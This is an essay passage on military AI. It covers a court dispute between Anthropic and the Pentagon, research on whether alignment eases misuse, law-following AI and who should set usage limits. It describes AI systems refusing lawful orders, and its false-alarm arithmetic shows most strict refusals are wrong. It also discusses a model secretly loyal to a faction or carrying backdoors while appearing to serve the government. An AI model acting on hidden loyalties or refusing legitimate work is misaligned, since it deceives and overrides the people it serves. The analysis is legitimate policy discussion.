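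*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade group that backed Anthropic in court, describes how the judges disagreed about that phrase. The majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive, so the risk depended on "what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She wrote that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk merely by being willing to enforce contract limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

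The majority's test makes sense for a commander during an operation, because a model that stops is equally useless whether or not its developer planned the refusal. The test is less helpful for deciding what to do next. An army can plan around a limit that a supplier has stated openly, or buy from someone else, but if a supplier is secretly sabotaging its products, the army has to find and remove all of them.

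### Can better alignment make misuse easier?

The Pentagon wanted a model that would do whatever its lawful user asked. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that making systems follow people more closely can reduce one danger and increase another. Their subject is future AI that surpasses humans at virtually all intellectual work. If such a system pursued its own goals, it might take power from everyone. But a would-be dictator could not use it to carry out a long and complicated plan unless it reliably did what he wanted, and alignment techniques are what make it reliable. They think several of these techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse:

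- *Learning from feedback* means training a model towards the answers that people, or another model, prefer. Developers usually aim for answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty also make the model more useful to a malicious user. Training for harmlessness works against this, but users can exploit conflicts between the three aims, and a small amount of further training can undo it.
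- *Representation engineering* changes a model's behaviour by inserting patterns into its internal activity, for example to make it more honest. The same method can make it less honest. It requires access to the model's inner workings, so it is mostly open to designers, thieves who have stolen the model, and anyone who can download it.
- *Corrigibility* means that a system lets people correct its goals. This is valuable if the goals are wrong, but anyone who gains control of the system can then give it worse ones.

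Anthropic researchers themselves warned in 2022 that constitutional AI, a form of learning from feedback, makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

The colonel who wanted to punish a village shows how this could work on a smaller scale. A more helpful model would write him a more convincing false report about the clinic. A corrigible one would let him remove the clinic from its list of protected sites, if he had the access.

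Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think the tradeoff is inevitable, partly because it depends on the alignment target. A system that gave weight to the interests of everyone it might affect would leave nobody outside the group it served. They accept that this is less reassuring in practice, because people with enough access could retrain the system to serve themselves. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned well enough not to seize power, but not so closely that its users could direct it in every detail.

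They also distinguish *static* alignment, in which a system keeps the goals its target had at one time, from *dynamic* alignment, in which the system's goals change with its target's. Suppose a general overthrows the government. A dynamically aligned military system that answers to whoever commands the army would now obey the general, while a statically aligned one would keep following the old rules. Static alignment therefore makes misuse harder, but the system could become misaligned if an elected parliament lawfully changed those rules, because it would still follow the old ones.

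Other measures may avoid the tradeoff. Researchers working on *robustness* try to keep a system's behaviour stable under unusual or manipulative inputs, without giving anyone finer control over its goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also favour social measures, such as reducing competition between developers, having outsiders assess risks before a system goes into use, and making clear who is liable for harm. These should reduce both misuse and misalignment, or at least not worsen one while reducing the other.

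They call their conclusions speculative and say that current systems may face only a milder version of the tradeoff. For targeting software, it is better to make the software reliable and put the protection against a malicious commander somewhere he cannot remove it. Relying on poor alignment for that protection would be a mistake, because software that often ignores its users' intentions would also endanger civilians under good commanders, and most of the recorded failures seem to have involved people trying to hit a military target.

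### Systems that refuse unlawful orders

One option is to build a limit on obedience into the AI system itself. Soldiers must refuse manifestly unlawful orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, argues that developers should build AI agents for government and other high-stakes work with a similar limit. These agents would be loyal to their principals only within the law, unlike what the paper calls "AI henchmen", which would break the law whenever that served their principals.

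O'Keefe and colleagues point out that language models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language, so developers could train them to respect a broad set of laws, including core parts of criminal and constitutional law. Earlier scholars mostly imagined translating a few laws into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues also propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents, much as it does on companies. An AI system that refuses an order can prevent a crime, whereas commanders' criminal liability takes effect only after people have died.

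A system like this would be misaligned with a commander who ordered a massacre but aligned with the state whose laws forbade it. It would also meet the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses", at least in theory. But it would not enforce Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons, because some autonomous attacks are lawful. The model in the mountain road example was following its developer's policy rather than the law.

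Knowing the law would not have helped in the warehouse case either, because even a system that understood the law of war perfectly would have relied on the same outdated record. Law-following AI can stop a commander who admits to an unlawful purpose, or whose unlawful purpose is obvious from the data, but it offers little protection against mistakes.

False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of 10,000 orders are unlawful. A strict system refuses 90 per cent of the unlawful orders and 1 per cent of the lawful ones. It stops nine unlawful orders and about 100 lawful ones, so about 11 in 12 of its refusals are wrong. A system that refuses only in clear cases might stop six unlawful orders and five lawful ones. This is a good argument for holding AI to the same standard as soldiers. When there is time, the strict system could instead refer the 109 orders it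 doubts to a military lawyer, who would not have to read all 10,000.

Somebody also has to decide what the law means. If the system must accept the government's legal advice, a leader can get around it by appointing compliant lawyers. If it relies on its own reading, the developer who trained it has much influence over what the army can do. Courts could decide, but they usually take months. A legislature could reduce the problem by listing the most serious prohibitions in advance, such as those against killing prisoners or firing on peaceful protesters, and leaving less clear cases to people.

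### Systems with a secret loyalty

A system could also refuse orders because it is secretly loyal to someone else. Suppose a senior engineer arranges for a military planning model to favour one political faction while appearing to serve the whole government. This is misuse, because the engineer is using the system to cause harm intentionally. The officers who rely on the model do not know about the engineer, so if they notice anything, they will see a system pursuing an aim they never gave it, which looks like misalignment.

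Ngo's idea of a misaligned coalition would cover the engineer and the model together, but the government would still have to arrest the engineer and retrain the model.

DeepMind's definitions work reasonably well if the engineer acted against the company's wishes, but badly if the company's leaders ordered the loyalty themselves. The system would then be doing what its developer intended, and no user would be using it against that intent, so a deliberate attempt to seize power would count as neither misalignment nor misuse. It is clearer to say that the system is aligned with the faction and misaligned with everybody else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore recommend that safety tests routinely consider misuse by a system's designers as well as by its users.

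The Pentagon raised a version of this fear about Claude when Michael's memo warned that a model from a hostile company might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the record to explain how these would get into the model or why the Pentagon's own tests would miss them. The general concern is still reasonable, because tests cover only some of the situations in which a hidden loyalty might matter. But a public argument with a customer is little evidence that a company is hiding something, and a disloyal engineer could also work at a company that accepts every demand.

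The faction could also be inside the government. A president might ask a supplier for a model that puts his interests above the courts and the constitution. To guard against this, no person or office should be able to change a military model alone, and inspectors who answer to different authorities should be able to examine how the developer trained it. The inspectors should also review its refusals, since a model that serves a faction could refuse a legitimate order and cite the law as its reason.

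### Who should set the limits?

Some people object that a company has no right to impose limits on a state's armed forces, even if it is completely open about them. AFPI, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals case, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But Joel Thayer, a senior fellow there, argues that a company cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president who fights a war badly. A company with different values might also refuse to let the army defend an ally.

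The main reply is that declining to sell something is different from forbidding its use. Amodei said publicly that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not to private companies. Anthropic also did not have much of a veto, because the Pentagon could buy from another developer. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many to choose from, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after the break.

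Democratic authority also rests with Congress and the courts, not just the current defence secretary. Congress can permit autonomous weapons, ban them or decide when the government may compel a company to help, and courts can review the result. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's request for a rehearing argued that the appeals ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. That is the company's own description, but letting an official punish a supplier for openly stating its terms does not obviously give voters more control over war.

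Thayer's objection is stronger when an army cannot leave quickly. The Pentagon allowed itself about six months to remove Claude from its systems, during which a supplier's limits could constrain real operations. The constraint would last longer if only two or three companies made good enough models and all of them imposed the same terms. If a company states a limit before signing the contract, the army can choose another supplier or plan around it. But a limit that is introduced during a war, or that requires a phone call for each exception, comes close to the private veto that Thayer describes.
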